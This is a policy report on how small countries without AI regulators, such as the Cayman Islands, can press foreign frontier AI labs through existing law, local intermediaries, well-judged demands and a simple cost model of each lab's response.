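# How small countries without AI regulators influence foreign frontier AI labs

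## Small countries, foreign labs and the missing regulator

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in nearly every country use these models, but only a handful of countries make them, and most of the others have no public body with legal power over the companies that do. An official in a small country may want a chatbot to check its users' ages, or to stop giving a certain kind of answer, and find that no local law mentions AI developers and that the company has no local office. The country can still try to influence the company, mostly indirectly, through laws written for other purposes, companies that stand between the lab and its users, the influence of larger regulators, and persuasion.

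### Where the models come from and how they arrive

Advanced model development remains concentrated in a few countries, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the survey counted 50 notable models from American companies in 2025 and 30 from Chinese companies. Many notable models are not frontier models, which fewer developers produce.

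Legal scholars distinguish between developer states, where companies make frontier models, and deployer states, where businesses only adapt finished models to particular uses. *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, names the United States and China as the main developer states and adds that France and very few others also host companies building the most advanced systems. The categories overlap, because developer states also deploy models, and a deployer that fine-tunes a finished model, or trains it further on extra data, becomes something of a developer.

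Most people in a deployer state use a model through a phone app or a website. With the app, Apple or Google acts as an intermediary between the lab and the customer. According to OpenAI's help page *Multi‑currency billing*, the app store manages subscriptions bought in the app, while a subscription bought on the website is a direct sale. Programmers can instead pay for an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and receive its replies. Local firms use APIs to build their own products, such as a bank's customer-service assistant, and the bank's customers may never learn which lab's model it uses.

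Whom an official can reach depends on how people in the country get access to a foreign lab's model. If they subscribe through a website, the user is the only party inside the country, but if they use a bank's assistant, the official can also approach the bank, which is licensed and has a local address.

Hacker and colleagues are optimistic because of this difference. Adapting a model takes about the same resources as ordinary software development, so they expect many modest deployers, compared with only a few giant developers. A state can penalise a local deployer without help from another government. Firms that obey the rules have a reason to sue competitors that don't, so private lawsuits can help with enforcement. The regulator also has less trouble hiring, because it isn't competing with a few very rich companies for people who understand the technology. They conclude that even small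 jurisdictions have a real chance of enforcing their own rules on deployment, which they could rarely do with online platforms.

The argument holds only if the local market of deployers is diverse and competitive, as Hacker and colleagues themselves say. A country with two banks and one telephone company will not meet that condition. Deployers also cannot fix every problem: if a model gives dangerous answers, a bank can filter its own assistant but not the developer's app on its customers' phones. Hacker and colleagues are much more pessimistic about influencing foreign developers. They think that only a few "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules abroad, and that other states will influence developers only by acting together.

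### What counts as small, and as having no regulator

This report counts a state as small if it has roughly ten million people or fewer. The threshold comes from the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group that Singapore helped found in 1992. The Forum brings together states with populations under ten million, according to Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visit to Singapore under the 9th Forum of Small States Fellowship Programme* (2020). It has 108 members, more than half of the UN's membership, according to the ministry's *Small States*. The Forum does not seem to apply the limit strictly, since the envoys on the 2020 visit included those of Malawi and Uganda, both well above it. Larger states that supply evidence, such as Australia and Canada, count as middle-sized.

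Population is only a rough guide to bargaining power. Singapore is under the population limit for a small country, yet Google has committed more than US$850 million there and Amazon's cloud business is investing a further S$12 billion by 2028, according to *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. Most small countries have nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

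An AI regulator is a public body with legal power over AI developers as such. Privacy commissioners, consumer agencies and online-safety authorities are not AI regulators, even where their powers reach an AI product. They can act only on the part of a problem that their statutes cover. A privacy commissioner, for example, may be able to stop a lab from collecting children's data but have no power over what the lab's model tells those children. A national AI strategy does not create an AI regulator either.

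Small European Union members such as Malta and Estonia have an AI regulator in Brussels, whether or not they have one at home, because the European AI Office centrally enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Small countries outside the EU are in a harder position.

### The Cayman Islands

The Cayman Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean with a large offshore finance industry, are a near-extreme example of that position. They are an imperfect example because they are not a state, but they have their own parliament and laws on data and finance. Their population was 90,577 at the end of 2025, according to *Unemployment Rate as of December 2025 is 2.6%*, a release from the islands' statistics office (ESO). If every resident paid a lab $20 a month, the lab would take in about $22 million a year.

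Deasey-Weinstein's *When the framework doesn't fit* describes building AI governance in the islands with a small civil service and no dedicated regulator. Deasey-Weinstein leads the AI strand of the islands' digital strategy taskforce, and so writes as both an insider and an advocate. Deasey-Weinstein considers a stand-alone AI regulator "illogical at our scale" and would instead equip the existing financial supervisor and the Ombudsman, who oversees data protection, to handle AI risks. Europe's experience gives the argument some support. The EU set aside roughly €1 billion for its AI Act, yet only 8 of its 27 member states had named a single point of contact. In May 2026 it provisionally agreed to postpone the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

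Premier André Ebanks told the Cayman Islands parliament in March 2026 that the government aimed to have a draft legislative framework for AI by the second quarter of 2027, and had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or write a single AI act. Cayman Islands Parliament's *Parliamentary Question No. 83* (2026), the record of that answer, also describes a new civil service policy, then awaiting final sign-off, under which no department may buy, pilot or deploy an AI system without a coordinated review. The government would so control its own AI purchases before it had any law on AI companies.

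The two bodies can do less today than their names suggest. The Cayman Islands Monetary Authority oversees the financial services industry, according to CIMA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It can ask a bank how it uses a model, but this power does not extend to OpenAI, which is not a Cayman bank. By early 2026 the authority had issued no guidance specific to AI, according to Cayman Finance's *The use and regulation of artificial intelligence offshore*. Lawyers at the offshore firm Harneys wrote the article, and they knew of no offshore jurisdiction that comprehensively regulated the technology.

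The Ombudsman's powers extend further. The islands' Data Protection Act can apply to an overseas company, but only if the company seeks out Cayman residents. According to the Cayman Islands Ombudsman's *Guide to Data Protection Act for Data Controllers*, the Act covers a social network that solicits residents as users, but not a foreign service that they can merely open in a browser. OpenAI lists the Cayman Islands among the places where it supports ChatGPT, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that amounts to seeking residents out. An overseas company that falls under the Act must nominate a representative in the islands who bears all its obligations there, according to the Cayman Islands Ombudsman's *Do you need a local representative?*.

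A Cayman company that directs an AI system to process personal data is the "data controller", the party that decides why and how the data is processed, and is responsible for complying with the Data Protection Act. *AI in the Cayman Islands* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ogier, notes that a supplier that only follows the company's instructions has no primary obligations under the Act. If a Cayman bank's AI assistant mishandles customer records, the Ombudsman therefore deals with the bank, and any pressure on the lab has to come through its contract with the bank.

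Bermuda, another British territory with a large finance industry, is taking a similar approach. In August 2026 its financial supervisor proposed a guidance note on how existing rules apply to AI, with no new AI law, licence or prior approval, according to Walkers' *BMA consults on AI guidance for Bermuda financial services sector* (2026). Again the duties fall on local financial firms that use AI, not on the companies that make the models.

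### How a lab can respond

A lab that receives a demand from a small country without an AI regulator can change its product worldwide, change it only in that country, ignore the demand, or withdraw from the country.

A worldwide change is the most valuable change a small country can get from a lab, and the hardest to get. A lab has reason to make one when running two versions would cost more than running one, or when it was already leaning towards the change. The EU obtains worldwide changes often enough that the pattern is known as the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules to all their customers because one standard is cheaper to run than several. In its de jure form, other governments copy EU rules into their own law. The Cayman Data Protection Act, which Ogier describes as broadly aligned with the EU's data protection regulation, looks like an example of this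 copying, and the Harneys lawyers expect the EU's AI Act to influence offshore rules in the same way. No small country has a comparable effect of its own.

To change its product in only one country, a lab has to geofence it, which means giving users a different service depending on where they are. Geofencing suits demands that the lab can meet in one place without retraining the model, such as an age check or a local crisis number. Labs are able to do this, and OpenAI has offered a customised ChatGPT to governments that join its infrastructure partnerships, through its OpenAI for Countries programme. But those partners bring something to the deal, and a small country with a complaint is in a weaker position to ask for its own version.

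A lab risks very little by ignoring the demand if it has no staff or assets in the country and doesn't expect a larger government to take up the matter. Replying courteously without changing anything also counts as ignoring it.

AI companies routinely leave countries unserved, so withdrawing from one is less drastic than it sounds. Companies list the places where they allow access, and the lists differ. In mid-2026 the Cayman Islands appeared in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* but not in OpenAI's list for its API or in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, which covers its chatbot. A Cayman resident could therefore use ChatGPT, but a Cayman firm had no approved way to build a product directly on either company's models from the islands. Even Canada, with about 40 million people, had to wait when Anthropic opened Claude to users in 95 countries in 2023, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic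 brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* reported.

These gaps are poor evidence of how a lab reacts to a dispute with a government, because neither company gives a reason for leaving out the Cayman Islands. The pattern in OpenAI's lists suggests a more mundane explanation, since every place that has ChatGPT but not the API is a territory or outlying region of another state, such as Bermuda or Greenland. Anthropic's list also omits Nicaragua and Eritrea, two independent small countries that OpenAI serves. The lists do show that a lab can leave out a small market with little explanation and little apparent consequence for itself.

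Withdrawal also fails to cut off every user. OpenAI may block accounts that people use from unsupported places, and it refuses payment methods from them, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Yet companies from barred regions kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). If a lab leaves a small country, determined users may keep their access while schools and law-abiding firms lose theirs. Governments and developers in small states already worry about a cut-off that they did nothing to provoke. RSIS quotes one regional AI developer who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?"

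### Why Australia appears so often

The best-documented cases of a government without an AI regulator pressing foreign technology companies come from Australia, whose population of about 27 million is nearly three times the limit for a small country. Australia had no AI regulator at the time, though its government has since planned one. It did have an online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, whose powers to issue notices and seek penalties cover some AI services. Few small countries have an equivalent, and none has as many customers for a company to lose.

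Australia's record is therefore best read as an upper bound on what a smaller country can achieve. An official in a country of five million or fewer should expect no better from a move that a company disregarded when Australia made it. When Australia succeeded, the official has to work out how much of the success was due to the size of its market or eSafety's statute, and how much to things a small ministry could copy, such as a precise request backed by good evidence.

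Speed may loosen this limit somewhat. Deasey-Weinstein writes that in the Cayman Islands every relevant decision-maker fits in one room, and the government can pilot an approach and revise it within months. That helps with a letter to a lab or a condition in a government contract. Legislation moves more slowly even there. When asked in March 2026 when an AI act would take effect, Ebanks said it was premature to guarantee any date.

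## Choosing a demand and estimating the lab's response

The wording of a demand largely determines how much a lab would have to spend or change to comply, and a small country controls little else. Suppose a ministry is worried about children using chatbots. It could ask a lab to check ages at sign-up, which the lab can do for that country's users alone. Or it could ask the lab to train its next model never to discuss certain subjects with a child, which would change the product for every user. The lab might have to spend a few million dollars to meet the first request, and it will almost certainly refuse the second.

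### Demands a lab can meet in one country

A separable demand is one that the lab can meet in a single country. Whether a demand is separable depends mostly on how early in the product's development the change must be made. The lab first trains a model on a huge body of text, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. It then builds a product around the finished model, adding standing instructions, filters, user accounts and a payment page. The software around the model can check a user's location and behave accordingly, but training produces one model that all users share.

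In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether EU rules on AI would spread abroad, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) use "early forking" to describe a company changing a basic feature at the start of development and then having to maintain two versions of the technology. They count the expense of maintaining both among the causes of the Brussels effect, which depends on the company wanting to stay in the EU. A small country that asks for an early change is more likely to get nothing, because a lab can do without customers there.

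Age checks belong to the outer layer because the lab adds a step when someone in the country opens an account and leaves the model unchanged. Content limits are nearly as easy to add if a filter or a standing instruction can enforce them, for example by directing users who ask about voting to the electoral commission's website during a campaign. However, the model can still produce the forbidden answer, and a determined user may coax it out or avoid the limit by appearing to connect from another country.

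A privacy notice takes a lab even less work, since it has probably done most of the drafting already. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked AI companies' privacy policies over time and found that they still use the terminology of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The policies show little influence from the EU's newer AI Act, which only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentions, in a supplementary document. An official whose national law borrows the GDPR's vocabulary can therefore ask for a few paragraphs in a policy that already uses the same terms. The gain is also small, because a notice changes only what users can read about the lab's conduct.

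Small countries might sensibly start by asking a lab to name a local contact. This requires no change to the product, and in later disputes it gives officials someone to write to who must answer.

### Demands that change the model or the company

A lab cannot change its training methods for one country without building a second model. It also cannot protect a model from theft in only one country, because a thief who copies the model from a server in Virginia can use it anywhere. Internal safety testing is similar, because the lab tests a model before release and its decision then applies to the whole model.

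The law is also weaker here, because the conduct happens abroad. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* illustrates this with Google Books, which lets people search inside scanned books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use. Because copyright is territorial, Google avoided liability in the EU for the scanning, although Europeans could use the service. The paper compares the scanning to training an AI model and the display of snippets to deploying one. Like European rights holders, an official in a small country has a say over what appears on local screens but very little over how the company made it.

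Some demands of this kind can be replaced with requests that are much easier to grant because they leave the lab's development process alone. A country that cannot make a lab test its models differently can ask to see the results of the tests the lab already runs, or ask it to test the released product in the national language. It can also ask the lab to keep one feature, such as a voice mode that imitates real people, switched off locally until the results arrive.

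Meeting a separable demand changes the product only locally, which protects local users only from what their own use of it might do to them. If a criminal abroad uses a model to write fraudulent messages to the country's pensioners, an age check or content filter inside the country does nothing about it. Such harms depend on how the model behaves everywhere, which a small country can't change by itself.

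The other drawback is that changes made for one country rarely reach others. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a US trial over teenagers' addiction to social media for up to US$18 billion. It promised new safety features, including a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. A Meta spokesperson said the changes were specific to the United States (Karadeglija, *New child safety measures Meta pledged in U.S. settlement*, 2026), and Canadian teenagers did not get them. If Meta did not extend a finished feature to Canada, a country of five million should not expect to get such features without asking.

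The settlement does help such a country in one way, because a company that has built a feature can switch it on elsewhere for far less than it cost to build. The official can therefore copy a demand from the settlement and ask for something that already works and that the company has defended in public.

A few separable changes may also spread because withdrawing them looks bad. The EU requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. Siegmann and Anderljung see a modest chance that companies will show such labels elsewhere too, because customers might come to regard removing them as dishonest.

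### A simple model of the lab's decision

An official can estimate how a lab will respond by comparing what each response would cost the lab. Lancieri and colleagues describe this choice as a three-step game. First, a government regulates conduct inside its borders. The company then complies, evades (for instance, by moving the regulated activity to a country with laxer rules), or leaves if both are too expensive. Finally, the government tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

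They consider evasion fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can respond. But they note that large countries are best placed to extend their laws in this way. A small country's threat to take this final step is weak, so ignoring its demand is more attractive than it would be in Europe.

The lab has four costs to compare:

- Complying locally costs *C*: legal advice, engineering and upkeep for one country.
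- Complying worldwide costs *W*, which for a change in training will usually be many times *C*.
- Ignoring the demand costs *p* × *F* + *q* × *B*. Here *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance that the country collects it, *B* is the revenue lost if the country blocks the service, and *q* is the chance of a block.
- Withdrawing costs the revenue *R* that the lab earns in the country.

The lab picks the cheapest option. Complying locally costs less than ignoring the demand when *q* is greater than (*C* − *p* × *F*) ÷ *B*, and this threshold is the most useful number in the estimate.

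In a hypothetical country of five million people, 1.5 million use the lab's chatbot. Five per cent of those users, or 75,000 people, pay $20 a month, so the lab earns $18 million a year there. Meeting the demand locally would cost the lab $2 million. The country can impose a $10 million fine but has only a 10% chance of collecting it, for reasons a later section explains, so the expected cost of the fine is $1 million. Blocking the service would last six months and cost the lab $9 million.

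If there is no chance that the country will block the service, ignoring the demand costs the lab $1 million and complying costs $2 million, so the lab ignores it. Each percentage point added to that chance raises the cost of ignoring the demand by $90,000. The two costs are equal when the chance of a block is about 11%.

Keeping the same assumptions per person and shrinking the population gives a much bleaker answer.

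| | 5 million people | 1 million | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying locally | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Ignoring, with no risk of a block | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Ignoring, with a certain six-month block | $10m | $2.8m | $1.9m |
| Withdrawing for a year | $18m | $3.6m | $1.8m |
| Chance of a block at which complying becomes cheaper | 11% | 56% | never |

In the smallest country, the lab would leave rather than spend $2 million on compliance, even if it were certain to be blocked for not complying. A country needs roughly 560,000 people before its market is worth that much to the lab. The Cayman Islands, with about 90,000, would be worth around $330,000 a year on these assumptions, so a rational official there would not ask for anything that costs the lab more than that. The table overstates the leverage of small countries, because it assumes that a state of half a million could credibly fine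 a company more than five times what it earns there.

There is also a limit to what a country can get by pressure alone. In the country of five million, no threat can cost the lab more than $18 million a year, because that is what it would lose by leaving. If a change in training would cost $50 million, the lab will not make it just to satisfy this country. Ten such countries acting together would change the calculation, and a later section covers that case.

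The official can change the cost of compliance more easily than any other number in the model. Halving it from $2 million to $1 million lowers the threshold to zero, because the expected fine alone then equals that cost. Getting the same result through the courts would require doubling the fine or the chance of collecting it. A country can halve the lab's cost by accepting an age-check method the lab already uses elsewhere, allowing a year to comply, or dropping a requirement to store records locally.

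Better figures would make the exercise more useful. A question in the national household survey would show how many people use the chatbot, and banks or the central bank may be able to total the card payments to the lab. The cost of compliance is harder to find out, but an official can ask the lab, which has a reason to give a number if it objects to a demand because of its cost.

### What the model leaves out

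In the model, the cost of a block is the lab's lost revenue, but the lab would also save the cost of serving 1.5 million people, most of whom pay nothing. If serving the country costs half the revenue, a six-month block costs the lab $4.5 million and the threshold doubles to about 22%. But the $18 million in revenue recurs every year, while much of the $2 million is a one-off cost, so a lab that thinks several years ahead has little reason to leave over an age check.

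Sales to businesses can matter more than subscriptions. Suppose that local banks, hospitals and ministries pay the lab a further $10 million a year to build its models into their own systems. A six-month block that also covered them would cost the lab $14 million, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. These customers also have lawyers and licences, and may refuse to buy from a supplier in open conflict with the government. But blocking these sales also hurts the country, and the lab knows that a government whose tax office runs on its model will hesitate to cut it off.

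Precedent usually works against a small country, because a lab that agrees to one country's demand has to expect more requests. Suppose the lab thinks that nine similar countries will follow, and that each repeat will cost $500,000 because the engineering already exists. Agreeing to the first demand then costs a total of $6.5 million, and the threshold rises to 61%. A lab may therefore refuse even a trivial request because of what other countries might ask for next. An official can reduce this concern by asking for something that larger countries already require, so that agreeing sets no new precedent.

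The effects on reputation and staff opinion are harder to quantify. A refusal that looks indifferent to a child's death may embarrass a lab in markets that matter to it, and employees who joined to build safe products may side with the small country. Both effects depend on someone outside the country hearing about the dispute. A well-documented complaint about a serious harm can damage the lab more than the fine would, but people outside the lab probably won't hear about a complaint over a missing privacy notice.

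A lab's response also depends on how its product works. Lancieri and colleagues list three costs of serving countries with conflicting rules: working out what each law requires, adapting the product, and losing the benefit of having all users on one network. The last matters a lot for a social network, whose users want to reach people abroad, but hardly applies to a chatbot, since one person's conversations do not depend on who else has an account. Splitting off one country is therefore cheaper for an AI lab than for Facebook, which makes the lab more likely to accept separable demands but also makes leaving the country cheaper.

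### How often companies hold back models

Companies often warn that regulation will deprive a country of their products. The best evidence on how often this happens with AI is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared when each model was released in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

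The researchers found that 11% of the 375 releases reached the EU late or not at all, and 7% the UK. That makes 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine seem to have had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text products. This fits the distinction between separable and inseparable demands, because a rule about training data applies to the model itself. A company unsure whether its training was lawful cannot fix the problem with a local setting, so it delays its launch or stays out of the market.

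Companies have been readier to withhold models from the EU than from the UK, although the two have broadly similar data protection laws and the EU market is more than six times as populous. Lost revenue alone would predict the opposite. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that the EU enforces its rules more aggressively and was slower to explain how they apply to language models. If that is right, a small country that copies the GDPR but rarely enforces it is unlikely to face delays, but it will not change the labs' conduct much either. A country that enforces the rules but explains them clearly and early may avoid some of the delay.

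At least one of the delays was only partial. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on an index that combines many tests of ability. But developers in the EU could build on it from the day of the American release. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model. Meta held back the most, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15% in the UK.

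GovAI found fewer delays over time, and none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. US export controls caused more disruption in that period, leading Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and a restricted model called Mythos. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier to European access. A small country can lose a model for reasons unrelated to its demands, and critics at home may still blame the regulator.

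GovAI acknowledges that its attributions of cause are tentative and rest on public sources, and that the report has not gone through formal peer review. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers (Figueiredo, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, 2026).

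The study also has gaps that matter more to a small country than to Brussels. Its sample contains four American companies and no Chinese ones. It compares two large markets with a third and gives no rate for countries of five million people, where a release may be late only because the lab hasn't got round to it. The count of delays also doesn't show whether the delayed products were worse for the people who waited. According to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, one of the researchers, asked policymakers to treat delayed access as one factor when they design rules. That is a reasonable use of the figures, which also show that about nine in ten releases reached the EU on time.

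### Dropping one feature: Meta in Canada

Lancieri and colleagues name Russia, China, Spain, Australia and Canada as places where Google or Meta has pulled services to avoid complying with local rules. Canada is the longest-running recent case among the democracies, though Meta removed only part of its product there. Canada's Online News Act requires large platforms to pay publishers for the news they carry. Meta responded in 2023 by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and the block was still in place in November 2026, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026).

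The model above assumes that the lab either stays or leaves, but Meta kept its Canadian users and advertisers and gave up only the feature that triggered the payments. An AI lab can do the same. If a country's demand concerns voice, images or advice on medicines, the lab can switch off that feature locally and keep the subscriptions, at a cost far below the $18 million of full withdrawal. That meets the demand if the official wanted the feature gone, but not if they wanted it made safer.

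Three years later, the Canadian government looked ready to change its position. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told Politico that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year and that trade talks between Canada and the United States would "very likely" settle the matter. Heer, a Canadian technology blogger, read this as a pressure tactic in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (2026). He expected the government to weaken or repeal the law, as it had done with its tax on digital services. Marc Miller, the responsible minister, conceded that the news act and a companion law on streaming had not worked as quickly as hoped (MediaPolicy.ca, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). But he would not discuss the talks (Global News, *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says*,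 2026), and a deal on other terms remained possible. Murray's *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (2026) mentioned a regulatory case and the licensing of news to AI companies as other routes to a deal.

Australia had the same dispute, and in August 2026 its parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive, a levy of 2.5% on the local advertising revenue of large search and social media companies. Companies can't avoid the levy by dropping news, because it applies whether or not they carry any, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. They can reduce or eliminate it by making deals with at least eight Australian news businesses. A deal with a large publisher offsets 150% of its value and a deal with a smaller outlet offsets 200%, so paying publishers is cheaper than paying the levy. No single deal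 can offset more than a quarter of the levy.

Lawmakers elsewhere can copy the design, but it puts less pressure on labs in smaller markets. Australia's levy starts at A$250 million of local advertising revenue, which no lab earns in a country of five million. A 2.5% levy on the $18 million in the example would raise $450,000 a year. A lab that would have to spend $2 million to comply might well pay the levy for several years instead.

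### Google's warnings in Australia

Companies threaten to withdraw more often than they actually withdraw. In January 2021 Google told an Australian Senate hearing that it would stop offering its search engine there if the first version of Australia's earlier news-payment law passed. Parliament amended the bill and passed it the next month, and the search engine stayed. The threat probably helped win the amendments, so it is hard to say whether Google was bluffing.

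In November 2026 Google gave the Senate a milder warning about the Digital Duty of Care bill. The bill would require online services to take steps against harmful content, and one section called for age checks wherever a child might come across pornography. Rachel Lord, a policy manager for Google's YouTube, said this could oblige the company to check ages and shut under-18s out of "messaging, email and private file storage". Headlines gave Gmail as an example. Stan (2026), in *Google warns Australian safety bill could block teens from Gmail*, noted that Meta, TikTok and Snap raised similar concerns at the same hearing.

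Google was describing what compliance might force it to do, not announcing that it would leave. Lord also asked the senators to limit the section to services whose sole or predominant purpose is to distribute pornography, according to Information Age's *Google says Aussies face more age checks under 'duty of care'* (2026). Alternative wording is valuable to an official because it shows which words create the burden, but the official still has to check what the new wording would let through. A general-purpose chatbot that can write explicit stories does not exist mainly to distribute pornography, so Google's version would have exempted every such chatbot from the age check, including Google's own.

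Parliament passed the law on 25 November despite the warning, and the government's deal with the Greens had raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law covers AI chatbots as well as games and apps. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that it also requires annual risk assessments and lets users sue companies directly. Because the government planned a 12-month transition, nobody will know before late 2027 whether Australian teenagers lose their email accounts. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election, which gives a reluctant company a reason to wait.

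A fine tied to global revenue is attractive to a small country because it does not depend on the size of the local market. In the model, though, only the fine multiplied by the chance of collecting it matters, so a $100 million fine with a 1% chance of collection has the same effect on the lab as the $10 million fine with a 10% chance.

Google objected to Australia's bill publicly, while there was still time to amend it, because the Australian market was valuable enough to Google. A country of five million may get no warning, since a lab that dislikes a new rule can exclude the country from its next feature launch without giving a reason. Before publishing a draft rule, officials should show it to the lab and ask which products it would withhold and which wording would cause that. They should also ask local firms that build on the lab's models, because those firms would be the first to lose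 if officials guessed wrong.

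## Finding a rule to rely on in existing law or a neighbour's

A lab has little reason to fear a demand that has no basis in law. In the model above, the lab would lose nothing by ignoring it, because the country could neither fine the lab nor lawfully block its service. An official therefore needs a rule to cite before writing to anyone, even in a polite letter. The easiest place to look is the country's own laws. If nothing there fits, the country can borrow a rule from elsewhere, which usually takes a government decision or an act of parliament.

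### Laws the country already has

Norway's AI bill had fallen behind schedule by August 2026. In *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, Estep (2026) quoted Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, as saying that privacy law, the criminal code and copyright law still covered the development and use of AI despite the delay.

Even with such an assurance, an official needs to know whether a law supports a particular demand. That depends on which companies the law covers, which events trigger its duties, and what the regulator can do about a breach. Privacy law supports the age check from the last section if the statute requires a parent's consent before a company collects a child's data, because the lab needs some idea of its users' ages to know which of them need that consent. Consumer law may support it if the lab's terms set a minimum age that the lab does nothing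 to enforce, since parents could call those terms misleading.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 101 laws, guidance documents and strategies with provisions on general-purpose AI. They come from a search of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier lab, including Singapore, Switzerland and the EU itself. Twenty-five of the documents each govern a single sector, such as finance or health, and together contain about a quarter of the provisions. Four in five of the public bodies involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI was an issue. Relying on existing law is therefore common, though only ten of the 20 jurisdictions have sector documents.

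Financial supervision supplied the most provisions, in documents from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, the UK, Israel and India. None of them creates a statutory duty, yet the researchers classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable. They reasoned that a supervisor's letter to the firms it licenses is more than a suggestion, because a bank that disregards it can expect questions at the next inspection.

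Israel's anti-money-laundering authority extended an existing duty to AI with very little drafting. Banks and other reporting bodies already had to file a report when they suspected a crime, and the authority told them to do so when the suspicion arose from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Korea's financial guidelines ask companies to report AI incidents that could threaten the wider financial system, but they are weaker because they are voluntary and set no deadline or penalty.

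A supervisor can also ask banks about the lab itself. In June 2026 Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, warned financial firms that relying on critical suppliers, often overseas, made risks harder to assess and manage (Nayyar, 2026, *It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma*). A supervisor in a country of one million could send the same warning. Its banks would then have to question their AI suppliers, which are more likely to answer a paying customer than a foreign ministry.

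Chile's national consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. The evidence is thin, since it rests on one expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. The expert also conceded that agencies making policy this way raise a problem of democratic legitimacy. Still, the agency needed no new statute, and a country with fewer than Chile's 20 million people could use the same method.

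The clearest example in privacy law is the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own courts and data protection law, which added AI rules to its data protection regulations in 2023. Companies there may not deploy certain AI systems commercially unless they meet conditions that depend on outside certification. These were the only binding provisions on general-purpose AI that the researchers found in the United Arab Emirates. Privacy law is also the most likely of these laws to cover a lab directly, because many privacy statutes, like the Cayman Islands' act, apply to foreign companies that seek out local residents. But it governs only personal data, not the advice a chatbot gives.

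Computer-crime statutes punish the person who breaks into a system and rarely cover the maker of the tool. The reporting duties that accompany them are easier to adapt. India's cyber-response agency already required organisations to report certain incidents within six hours, and it has named AI-assisted attacks among those incidents.

India also offers a partial example for child protection. Under 2026 rules, online intermediaries must notify the authorities of material connected with offences that another statute already requires people to report, such as the sexual abuse of children. An intermediary that fails to act loses its legal protection for what users post. Schwab and colleagues found no other binding duty in force outside the EU for private companies to report serious AI incidents. The duty falls on the companies that carry the material, regardless of who made the model.

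Telecoms licensing is the least promising of these laws. A licence binds the network operator, so the regulator's main option is to order the service blocked, which a later section covers. Schwab and colleagues cite research on Indian telecommunications that found many detailed rules, but no duty triggered by an AI failure in itself.

Most borrowed duties have the same gap, because each keeps the trigger that lawmakers wrote for another problem. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to stop eating, no data leaks, no service goes down and no suspicious payment takes place. The official may find that privacy, cyber and financial law all apply to the company but don't cover the event. Sometimes a regulator can fix this by rewriting the trigger, as the Israeli authority did.

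### Local firms and foreign developers

Almost all of these cases bind a local firm. This fits the earlier point from Hacker and colleagues that even small jurisdictions can enforce rules on businesses that adapt finished models. They advise states to start by updating existing laws, both general ones, such as data protection, and those for single sectors, such as health or cars. They also expect some local firms to welcome rules for the labs, because a firm that builds on a model benefits if the developer has tested it properly and shares the liability.

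Hacker and colleagues give several reasons why regulating the developers is harder, and better drafting removes none of them. A regulator competes with the labs for the same few experts, knows far less about a model than the lab that built it, and may lose officials to the lab once they learn the subject. Money is a problem even for large governments. When Hacker and colleagues wrote, the EU planned to spend €46.5 million on its AI Office, and the UK had set aside €116 million for its AI Safety Institute. Few countries of five million people could match either sum.

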